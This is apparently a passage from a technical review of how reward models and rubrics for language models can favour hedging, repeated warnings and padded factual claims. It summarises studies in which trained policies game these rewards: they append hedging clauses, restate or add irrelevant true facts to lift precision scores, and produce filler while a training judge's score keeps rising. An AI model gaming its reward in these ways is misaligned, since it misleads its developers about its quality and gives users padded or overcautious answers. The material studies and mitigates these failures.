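If reward models give hedged answers lower scores, training language models on those scores should produce blunt answers. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT and Llama 2 models. The base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. But their tests, like those of Fein and colleagues, used questions with definite answers, and other rewards can favour caution.

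Harmlessness data may teach a reward model to favor disclaimers even on safe questions, since labelers may prefer replies with disclaimers when a question is risky.

Rubrics can reward caveats explicitly. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) rates safety from 1 (safest) to 5. A reply that engages with a prohibited request "without necessary precautions or disclaimers" scores 3, while one that offers a warning or general information, without endorsing the request, scores 2. The paper uses the scale only for evaluation. If a developer used it as a training reward, adding a disclaimer could improve the score of an otherwise similar reply. The word "necessary" leaves the judge to decide which replies need one.

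A judge can also encourage hedging by giving credit to any answer that mentions the right possibility. Suppose a model thinks three explanations of a symptom have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge awards 1 point if the answer names the true one. Naming only the likeliest earns 0.6 points on average, naming two earns 0.9, and naming all three earns 1. Each explanation is a different point, so removing duplicates doesn't help. The reward has to charge for wrong possibilities. With a cost of *c* for each one, naming an explanation of probability *p* changes the expected reward by

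$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 1, the threshold is one half, and the model should name only the most likely explanation.

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in a production search system at TikTok. A language model rewrote a user's query in light of the video the user had just watched. Its reward came from the search engine's own relevance model, and was high if the rewrite matched videos that people went on to click better than it matched videos they ignored. During a pilot, the language model learned to append clauses that named several things the user might have meant. These clauses raised the reward because the relevance model slightly favoured word overlap, and clicked videos tended to cover more of these meanings than ignored ones.

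The system also cut off rewrites at 30 tokens before scoring them. A rewrite that ran past the limit lost nothing for the excess. The reward metrics kept improving throughout, and Wen and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also tracked average length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit. They then multiplied the reward by two penalties:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,k}$$

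*L* is the length in tokens, and *k* is 1 if the rewrite hit the limit and 0 otherwise. Even a rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses only about 3% of its reward. To test the penalties, the researchers trained two models on the same week of data. The penalties reduced average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. The average relevance score for clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394. However, the comparison did not count hedging clauses, and the rewrites were search queries rather than answers for people to read.

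Image captioning gives a policy another reason to be vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a captioning model with a judge that compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image, and counts the errors. A caption can avoid explicit errors with phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B". The judge's instructions therefore treat a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim, and they do the same for repetition that adds no information. The method applies a further penalty to the reward *R*:

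$$R \leftarrow R \cdot \exp\!\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here *n*<sub>amb</sub> is the number of ambiguous phrases, and *n*<sub>free</sub> is an allowance that depends on the caption's length. With *c* = 0.1 and an allowance of two, for example, the first two hedges don't reduce the reward, while five hedges reduce it by 26%. Unlike a fixed penalty per hedge, this leaves room for occasional doubt. But the formula only counts phrases, so it's up to the judge to assess whether the doubt is justified.

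The designers also prevented short or non-committal captions from earning the maximum reward just because they give the judge nothing to check. If the judge finds no differences between the two captions, the reward is neutral. The paper acknowledges that a policy may still find ways to hedge that the phrase detector misses.

### Warnings across a conversation

A judge that receives only the latest question and reply cannot mark a warning down for being repeated from earlier in the conversation. Even a reward model that receives the whole conversation may make little use of it, as the experiments on attention showed.

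Suppose a user asks six questions about paracetamol, and every reply includes the liver warning. As before, the warning is worth 3 to the user once, and reading it subtracts 1 each time. A reward that scores each reply separately gives every warning a net value of 2, for a total of 12. Over the whole conversation, the six warnings are worth 3 − 6 = −3, whereas one warning would be worth 2. The same error occurs even if the reward accounts for repetition perfectly within each reply but ignores earlier replies.

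Replacing the sum over replies with another rule does not necessarily remove the incentive to repeat disclaimers. In the safety evaluation by Zheng and colleagues, the judge's template has space for one user instruction and one reply, and the conversation gets the score of its least safe reply. Suppose three replies discuss a prohibited topic in general terms. If each contains a disclaimer and scores 2, the conversation scores 2. If only the first contains a disclaimer and the others score 3, the conversation scores 3. Training a policy on this score would reward repeating the disclaimer in every reply.

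The same researchers measure usefulness in a way that does account for earlier replies. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 questions that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose. A user might ask how to impersonate a celebrity online, for instance, and then explain that the question is for a marketing course. In some of the 5,970 simulated conversations the user clarifies the purpose, while in others the user only objects, rephrases the question or says something like "I see". Each question has a checklist of about 18 pieces of useful information, from which a language model has removed duplicates. If *C*<sub>t</sub> is the set of items that reply *t* provides and *N* is the length of the checklist, then

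$$U_t = \frac{|C_t|}{N}, \qquad U = \frac{|C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_T|}{N}$$

*U*<sub>t</sub> measures one reply and ignores the others, while *U* is a coverage function over the whole conversation.

The benchmark defines redundancy as the share of items in a reply that earlier replies already provided. The table shows averages across 14 language models. Turn numbers count messages from both sides, so turn 12 is the model's sixth reply.

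| Conversation | Redundancy at turn 4 | Redundancy at turn 12 |
|---|---|---|
| User clarifies the purpose | 36.2% | 77.4% |
| User does not clarify | 44.2% | 59.2% |

With clarification, the models provided more new information early on and then began to run out of items, whereas without it they had little new to offer from the start. Some increase in redundancy is unavoidable with a finite checklist, so high redundancy late in a conversation does not by itself indicate a bad model. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest redundancy partly because its first replies provided only 10.5% of the items, which left many to add. GPT-5 mini had the highest redundancy, and provided 37.6% of the items at the start and 74.8% by the end.

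Scoring each reply separately would hide the repetition. First replies provided about 24% of the checklist on average. Replies after the user clarified provided about 32% each, and this figure stayed nearly constant as the conversation went on. Over six replies, the separate scores add up to roughly 184% of the checklist, although the conversations covered only 66.4% of it. A reward equal to that sum would count each covered item almost three times on average.

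The checklists contain useful information, not warnings, so these rates do not measure how often models repeat disclaimers. The item judgments are also noisy. Two of the researchers agreed with each other on 78% of them, and with the automatic judge on 72% and 79%. Some of the repetition may have been appropriate, since a user who repeats a question may want the same information again.

### Rules for telling needless repetition from useful restatement

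*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed rules for deciding whether a single response repeats itself needlessly. A language model judge receives a question, an image and one response. It marks the response as repetitive if the same conclusion, recommendation or disclaimer recurs back to back or frequently, or if the analysis, summary and final answer restate the same point, even in new words, without adding anything.

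The rules allow limited repetition for emphasis, similar wording in a list whose items differ, and one closing restatement of the answer. An answer with nine liver warnings is clearly repetitive under these rules. The three-sentence answer is borderline, because *w′* could count as a disclaimer repeated back to back or as limited emphasis. Rewording does not exempt *w′*, though it would under a rule that only matched words.

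The researchers had people label 2,500 responses to test how well language models apply the rules. The models they tested reached F1 scores of 81.6% to 88.2% on repetition, but only 56.1% to 62.5% on logical contradictions. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that had the problem with the share of problem responses that the model caught.) Needless repetition thus seems specific enough to label fairly reliably, at least within one response. The rules do not cover repeating a warning from an earlier message.

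Wang and colleagues then used the labels in training. They trained two Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In a second version of the training, a correct answer lost 0.05 points if a reward model flagged it for repetition, with similar deductions for other faults. They ran this check on only about 60% of responses to save computation. The table shows how many responses to the 2,415 test questions were repetitive.

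| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 33.0% | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 25.3% | 36.3% | 15.2% |

Repetition increased under a reward that gave every correct answer a score of 1, however repetitive it was. More repetition after training is therefore weak evidence that a reward is additive. The policy may repeat itself because the reward doesn't penalize repetition, or because going over a problem again helps it reach the right answer.

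The penalties reversed the increase and changed accuracy on these questions by less than 1 percentage point. On ten other benchmarks, average accuracy was 1.9 points lower for the 4B model and 0.7 points lower for the 8B model than with the correctness reward alone. The results come from single training runs. The judge that measured repetition had also helped label the reward model's training data, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases. A flagged answer lost 0.05 points whether it repeated a disclaimer three times or nine, so removing only some of the copies did not reduce the deduction.

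### What developers ask for

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a description of intended model behaviour from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues later proposed almost the same order. The Model Spec also listed long-winded caveats among the patterns to avoid, and said that models should state important caveats concisely. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

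In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic lists excessive warnings, disclaimers and caveats among the signs of too much caution. It also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both companies distinguish hedges that carry information from caveats that don't. A reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs has to learn that distinction from examples. Fein and colleagues found a penalty on hedged correct answers, which suggests that several reward models have learned it poorly.

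### How people respond to repeated warnings

Repeating a warning takes up reading time and can also make people pay less attention to it, an effect psychologists call habituation. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements while people viewed computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repeated exposure but partly recovered between days. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. In a three-week field experiment with warnings about risky phone apps, people heeded the warnings less over time, but the drop was smaller when the warnings' appearance varied.

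Clinicians respond to repeated alerts in a similar way. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. It also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The study was observational, so busy visits or difficult patients might explain part of the pattern.

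Habituation can make repeating a warning harmful in a way that coverage functions leave out. If a second liver warning makes the user more likely to skip the next warning, which might concern a different risk, the second warning has negative value even before counting the time it takes to read. The partial recovery between days suggests that repeating a warning in every message does more harm than repeating it after a break. These studies used pop-up warnings and clinical alerts, so a warning in a chatbot's answer may lose its effect at a different rate.

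Reminders can still help people who know what to do but fail to do it. Thakkar, Kurup and colleagues combined 16 randomised trials with 2,742 patients in *Mobile Telephone Text Messaging for Medication Adherence in Chronic Disease* (2016). Text messages roughly doubled the odds that patients took their medicine as prescribed, which would raise an adherence rate of 50% to about 68%. Most of the trials were short and relied on patients' own reports, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts once the messages become routine.

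## Rewards that count facts

When a reward counts correct claims, its formula determines the value of a repeated statement. Researchers developed these counts to measure the accuracy of long answers, and some now use them to train policies.

### From an answer to a score

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies, set the pattern. A language model splits a response into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. A verifier then compares each claim with passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and gives it a 1 if they support it and a 0 if they don't. As the pseudocode in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) shows, the score is the average of these verdicts. If *S* of *T* claims have support, the factual precision is

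$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

SAFE (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks claims against web search results instead. It also rewrites vague claims and drops irrelevant ones. A third system, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), extracts only claims that a search could confirm or refute, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. It works through the response one sentence at a time, using a few neighbouring sentences as context so that it can replace pronouns with names. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a language model reads up to ten results.

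When people checked 320 of these claims against the search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score can mean that the search found too little.

Precision alone favours short answers, since a response with one correct claim scores 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a recall term that rises until the response has *K* supported claims, and combine the two:

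$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The combined score is 0 if no claim has support. *FactAlign* (2024) sets *K* to 100, while VeriScore uses the median number of claims in the responses being compared. The VeriScore formula is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) now applies it with GPT-5 as the language model.

### Where a restated fact enters the count

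For a response with at most *K* supported claims, the combined score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

Let *K* be 20, and suppose a response makes ten distinct claims, all supported. It scores 20/30, or 0.67. If the response restates every claim once and the extractor lists each version, *S* and *T* both rise to 20 and the score rises to 1, the same score the response would get by adding ten new facts.

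Precision can also rise. Adding one supported claim, new or repeated, changes it by

$$\frac{S+1}{T+1} - \frac{S}{T} = \frac{T - S}{T(T+1)}$$

The gain in precision from adding a supported claim is zero if every claim already has support and positive otherwise. Suppose the paracetamol answer contains the dose *d*, the liver warning *w* and a false claim that paracetamol is an antibiotic, each counted as one claim. Its precision is 2/3. Adding the reworded warning *w′* raises it to 3/4, because the false claim is now a smaller share of the total.

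These calculations assume that nothing removes the duplicate. The VeriScore paper describes the extracted claims as a set, but *w* and *w′* are different strings, so the set can contain both. One sentence can also produce overlapping claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so a policy can earn several points for one statement.

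Some newer metrics remove duplicates. *TriQua* (2026) counts repeated facts once, which brings its totals for ChatGPT biographies closer to those of human annotators. Deciding which claims are duplicates is harder than removing them. *CREDENCE* (2026) measures redundancy by turning claims into vectors and flagging pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.92. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised the measured redundancy by 10 to 11 percentage points, mostly because it flagged claims that shared a topic but differed in content. With such a threshold, a person's year of birth and the year their reign began could count as one fact, and a warning about a different risk might earn no reward because it resembles *w*.

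### CORE: selecting distinct and informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model can exploit factual precision in *CORE* (unrelated to TikTok's CoRe system). They asked GPT-3.5 to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami in different words, and it produced several versions of the claim that he plays football. A small model they trained to write this way reached up to 80.6% factual precision on biographies (see the table below).

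Their remedy selects a subset of the extracted claims before the verifier checks them. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the method keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let *w*<sub>i</sub> be the claim's weight. The method solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

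One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The two liver warnings entail each other, so the method keeps at most one, and the precision of the answer with the antibiotic error returns to 2/3. The method also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from, because extractors sometimes distort the text.

With equal weights, the method keeps as many compatible claims as it can, and may keep a vague claim instead of the specific one that entails it. CORE therefore weights each claim by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A model estimates this probability given statements that hold for nearly any subject, such as "is a person" or "breathes". A claim with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Almost certain claims have weights near zero, so subtracting a small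 constant makes their weights negative and the method drops them.

These weights also counter the trick of listing every possibility. Suppose a response claims that a coin lands heads, that it lands tails, and that it lands both. The two simple claims alone would earn a precision of 50%. CORE selects the combined claim, which is the most surprising and is false, so the precision is 0.

To test the method, the researchers trained Mistral 7B to write repetitive text. One of their examples states a person's nationality in twenty different ways. The table compares the factual precision of this model and the ordinary Mistral model.

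| Topic and metric | Ordinary text | Repetitive text | Ordinary text, with CORE | Repetitive text, with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 78.0% | 49.6% | 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 80.6% | 61.3% | 14.5% |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9% | 84.9% | 78.3% | 32.7% |
| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4% | 87.3% | 71.3% | 1.8% |

Without CORE, repetitive text scored higher in all four tests. But GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored only 35.4% on biographies when trained to repeat itself, apparently because it often repeated false claims.

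The surprisal weights probably account for much of the drop in scores in the last column. Removing duplicates can't explain it by itself, because if a response makes one true point twenty times, deleting the copies leaves one true claim and a precision of 100%. Among rewordings that entail one another, the weights favour the most specific, which is also the most likely to be wrong. Dropping obvious claims may also leave nothing to score. The method can therefore penalise a correct but unsurprising answer, which may be why ordinary medical answers lost 12 points.

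The score depends on how accurately a model judges entailment. If the model misses a paraphrase, the repeat counts in full, and if it wrongly judges a new fact to be entailed, that fact isn't counted. Three entailment models gave nearly the same scores, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but that comparison used ordinary biographies and doesn't show how well the models agree on text full of paraphrases.

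### A reward with a logarithm

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a reward for reinforcement learning. They first had to speed it up, from about two minutes per response to under five seconds. A response in the wrong format receives −1, and any other receives

$$R = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims. The second rewards detail. In the third, *J* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the response to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights of the last two terms are λ and μ.

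The table shows the first two terms for three answers in which every claim is true, assuming that the extractor does not remove duplicates.

| Answer | *S* and *T* | *S*/(1 + *T*) | log(1 + *S*) | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, each stated once | 5 | 0.833 | 1.792 | 1.013 |
| Five claims, each stated twice | 10 | 0.909 | 2.398 | 1.149 |
| Ten distinct claims | 10 | 0.909 | 2.398 | 1.149 |

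The logarithm gives diminishing returns to the number of claims. Going from five claims to ten adds 0.61, and going from ten to fifteen adds 0.37. But it depends only on the count, so five restatements add as much as five new facts. A coverage function would give the restatements nothing.

Only the judge's term can distinguish the last two answers. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1. With λ at 0.1, stating five claims twice raises the reward by 0.136, which is more than the answer would lose if the repetition lost it the judge's preference. With λ at 0, the gain is 0.076, which is less than that loss. The judge's term deters repetition only if the judge dislikes it, but two of the three older judges in the test with reworded lists usually preferred the longer version.

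Setting λ to 0 still leaves a reward for extra claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out that the first term equals *P* × *T*/(1 + *T*), which grows with *T* when precision stays the same. An accurate answer of ordinary length gains little from this, since a forty-first true claim adds only 0.0006. An answer with errors can gain more. If 30 of its 40 claims are supported, it scores 30/41, or 0.73, and restating ten of the supported claims raises this to 40/51, or 0.78.

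Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model above the original model.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
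| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01), judge | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.1), judge | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the logarithm to the precision term improved both factual measures but made the answers worse overall. The researchers found that the policy had added general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a policy answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The judge's term reversed the decline in the win rate, although a larger weight on detail brought the problem back.

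The paper's main model uses λ = 0, so its results do not depend on the logarithm. The paper also doesn't report how many of the supported claims were distinct. Some of the 44.2 claims in the last row could be restatements, but the researchers describe the extra material as irrelevant, not repeated.

### Irrelevant claims in the 2026 reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five methods for making language models more factual, including *FactAlign* and the method of Chen and colleagues. Amatya's team could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested the resulting models on the same questions, none of the methods substantially improved on the model without that training.

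They then looked for filler, meaning claims that have support but don't address the prompt. With the reward of Chen and colleagues, 36% of the biographies contained filler, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the policy wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term and 0 on the judge's term.

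Removing claims automatically judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a set of general factual questions, for every model that gave long answers. These figures are upper limits. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic judgments of irrelevance.

The reward gives credit for filler, but the experiment doesn't show that training on it caused the filler. Among the models that answered at length, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and the policy trained on this reward had the lowest share. Removing the filler lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 7 points, compared with 4 for this policy. Amatya and colleagues also trained for only about a tenth of the original number of steps, and the reward barely rose.

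Irrelevance and repetition need separate tests. A relevance filter would keep a second liver warning in an answer about paracetamol, because the warning is relevant. A check for duplicates would miss an off-topic sentence about the history of aspirin. The study measured how common irrelevant claims were, but it gives only examples of repeated ones. In one biography, VeriScore counted two versions of the claim that a woman was a community leader, which differed only in using "a" or "an".

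One figure in its appendix does concern repetition. *FactAlign* trains a model towards responses whose *F*<sub>1</sub>@100 is above the model's own average. Although this score can credit repeats, the share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19% when Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, gemma-2b, in this way. The number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. This was a single run that omitted part of the original training data, and the repetition figure would miss paraphrases.

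The choice of *K* also affected the scores. Depending on which models the researchers used to calculate the median, *K* for biographies ranged from 5 to 29, and the untrained model's *F*<sub>1</sub>@*K* fell from 0.44 to 0.33 over that range. A higher *K* also means that more restated claims can add to recall.

### Weighting claims by importance

Equal weights also mean that a long answer can get the main point wrong and still score well. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then edit each answer to remove or falsify the most important piece of information. On questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original answers, 82.8% for the versions missing the key information and 76.6% for the versions that got it wrong.

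Their alternative, VITAL, has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question. Precision over the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key information was wrong. It barely changed when that information was missing, since precision covers only what the answer contains. To detect omissions, the researchers listed vital points from source documents and measured the share each answer included, which fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

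The labels reduce the value of filler but not of repetition. If the first liver warning is vital, its rewording is vital too, and both count towards vital precision. Restating a vital claim would then reduce the effect of an error in another vital claim on the score, as it does in FActScore.

### Counting against a fixed list

Recall does not reward repetition if it counts the items on a list of facts instead of the claims in the answer. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a list of claims without duplicates and asks for a text that includes all of them and no others. If the list contains *d*, *w* and a warning *x* about another risk, an answer with *d* and *w* has a recall of 2/3. Adding *w′*, which restates *w*, does not change the recall, but adding *x* raises it to 1. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a similar measure in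 which important facts on the list can count for more. Both papers still calculate precision over the claims in the answer, so restating a correct fact can reduce the effect of an error on precision.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use lists of facts for training. They build a list for each question by sampling eight answers from the model, extracting the claims, checking them against Wikipedia, and removing duplicates and minor points. During reinforcement learning, a verifier marks each listed fact as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the share of all listed facts that are marked consistent, and precision is the consistent share of the facts that the answer addresses, so repeating a listed fact within an answer changes neither score.

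A third part of the reward covers claims that are not on the list. A small model estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and the reward includes the average of these estimates, so repetition can once again raise the reward. If two claims score 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.70, and restating the first raises it to 0.77. In a variant, Li and colleagues average only over claims that the list does not cover, so restating a listed fact no longer raises the average.

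The table compares the full reward with simpler ones on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results are for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is measured against the model before this training.

| Reward | Recall up to 64 claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.403 | 0.760 | – |
| FActScore | 0.406 | 0.780 | 29.6% |
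| FActScore and number of claims | 0.652 | 0.757 | 70.3% |
| Fixed list and estimated truth | 0.668 | 0.783 | 79.3% |

Rewarding the number of claims produced most of the gain in recall, and the fixed list added a little more. But this test measures recall by counting supported claims, up to 64, so restating facts can also raise recall. A count of distinct facts is needed to tell whether the policy trained on the number of claims gave more information or partly repeated itself.

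## Checklists that add up points

With a rubric, as with the fixed lists of facts in the previous section, the reward depends on which listed items the answer covers, not on how many statements it makes.

The usual reward is a weighted sum. For each criterion *i*, a judge returns a verdict *s*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the rubric supplies a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula as

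$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes something to avoid, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. Once *w* meets a criterion for warning about liver damage, the repeat *w′* adds no points for that criterion unless the judge overlooked the first version.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. A response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive, where

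$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to one prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show that dividing all these rewards by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. Only the relative weights of the criteria matter, so the examples below count points and leave out the division.

### Two criteria for one warning

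Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for the dose, 3 for a warning about liver damage, 3 for saying that exceeding the dose is harmful, and 3 for a warning about allergic reactions. Sentence *w* meets both the liver criterion and the one about exceeding the dose. Sentence *x* warns about allergic reactions and is worth as much to the user as *w*.

| Answer | Value to the user | Points with all four criteria | Points without the general criterion |
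|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, *x* | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| *w*, *x* | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| *d*, *w* | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| *d*, *w*, *w′* | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| *d*, *w*, *x* | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The repeat adds no points, but the liver warning adds 6 the first time it appears. So an answer with two warnings and no dose scores higher than one with the dose and a single warning, although the user would prefer the answer with the dose.

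Overlapping criteria can also reward an actual repeat. If the general criterion required a closing note about the danger of exceeding the dose, *w* in the middle of the answer would earn 3 points and *w′* at the end would earn 3 more. Yang and colleagues show a real rubric of this kind from RubricHub, a dataset of automatically written rubrics. The user asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of the 16 criteria gives points for noting that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another gives points for a separate section, titled "Upper Age Limit", with the same information. A third gives points only if each of two synonyms for the injury appears at least twice, so using each synonym once earns nothing.

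If a rubric scores each reply in a conversation separately, every reply can also earn the liver criterion's 3 points again, as in the earlier example with six warnings.

Penalties can overlap in the same way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model inspect the policy's responses during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. The reward becomes

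$$r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where *h*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response shows habit *j* and λ is 0.5. Two penalties for the same habit would cost a response 1 point instead of 0.5, so a second check discards any new penalty that an existing one already covers. Late in training, the method scored 3.84 on a counselling benchmark, compared with 3.39 for the reward model alone, and 60.8 compared with 56.0 on a creative writing benchmark. These comparisons test the penalties as a whole, not the check for duplicates.

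### Finding duplicate criteria

One way to find overlap is to remove each criterion in turn and see whether the rest still separate good answers from bad ones. Without the liver criterion, an answer that only said "too much is dangerous" would earn full marks for its warning. The general criterion is redundant, because answers that name liver damage still get credit when it is removed, and the rubric loses only its partial credit for vague warnings.

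Comparing the wording of criteria is easier to automate. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, turn each criterion into a vector and average the cosine similarity of all pairs that reach at least 0.8. To test this redundancy score, they copied 60 expert-written rubrics and introduced one of eight faults into each copy. The score responded only to duplicated criteria. But the duplicates were deliberate rewordings, and the score could miss two criteria that share little wording but are met by the same sentence.

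Correlated verdicts are another sign that two criteria overlap, since responses tend to pass both or fail both. But a strong response also passes many unrelated criteria, so a high correlation does not prove that two criteria test the same point.

### Deleting and merging

The most cautious fix is to delete only exact copies of a criterion. *Many Voices, One Reward* describes a method in which a language model writes criteria in five roles, including user, domain expert and educator. A program then pools the criteria and removes any whose text has already appeared, but reworded duplicates stay in the rubric.

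The researchers keep overlapping criteria because, if several roles independently ask for the same thing, their agreement may be a sign that it matters, and merging the criteria would reduce its weight. They also tested having a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. With Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 55.1% to 47.1% on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one is objectively correct. Accuracy also fell for the four larger models they tested.

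This is good evidence against careless merging, but weaker evidence that duplicates help. The merging step also deleted criteria flagged as conflicting, and it may have deleted useful ones by mistake. The argument from agreement is also limited, because the five roles are one language model with five prompts and can share an error.

A designer could instead let agreement affect the weight directly, by merging the two liver criteria and giving the warning 4 points rather than 3. Adding the old weights would give it 6 points and still count the warning twice.

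Merging criteria can also go too far. When Aich and colleagues combined separate requirements into compound criteria, the rubric became harder to apply, but its average relevance score rose because each criterion touched on more of the task. A system that chose rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to favor ones that merge criteria that should stay separate.

### Dropping overlapping criteria together

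Yang and colleagues keep the full rubric but, at each training step, randomly drop a fraction *f* of its criteria and score all responses to the same prompt on the rest. As a result, satisfying a given criterion does not always increase the reward.

Duplicate criteria weaken this method. If *r* criteria test the same point and the program drops each independently with probability *f*, the point disappears from the reward with probability *f*<sup>r</sup>. When *f* is one half, that is 25% for two criteria and 12.5% for three. Block dropout puts similar criteria in a group and drops the whole group at once, which restores the probability to *f*.

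The researchers link criteria whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62, treat each linked set as a block, and split very large blocks. The grouping is imperfect. In the rubric about nursemaid's elbow, one block combines two different points, the usual age range and the correct name of the injury.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, then graded the models' responses to questions from separate benchmarks. In medicine, the score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training on science, the same model's responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

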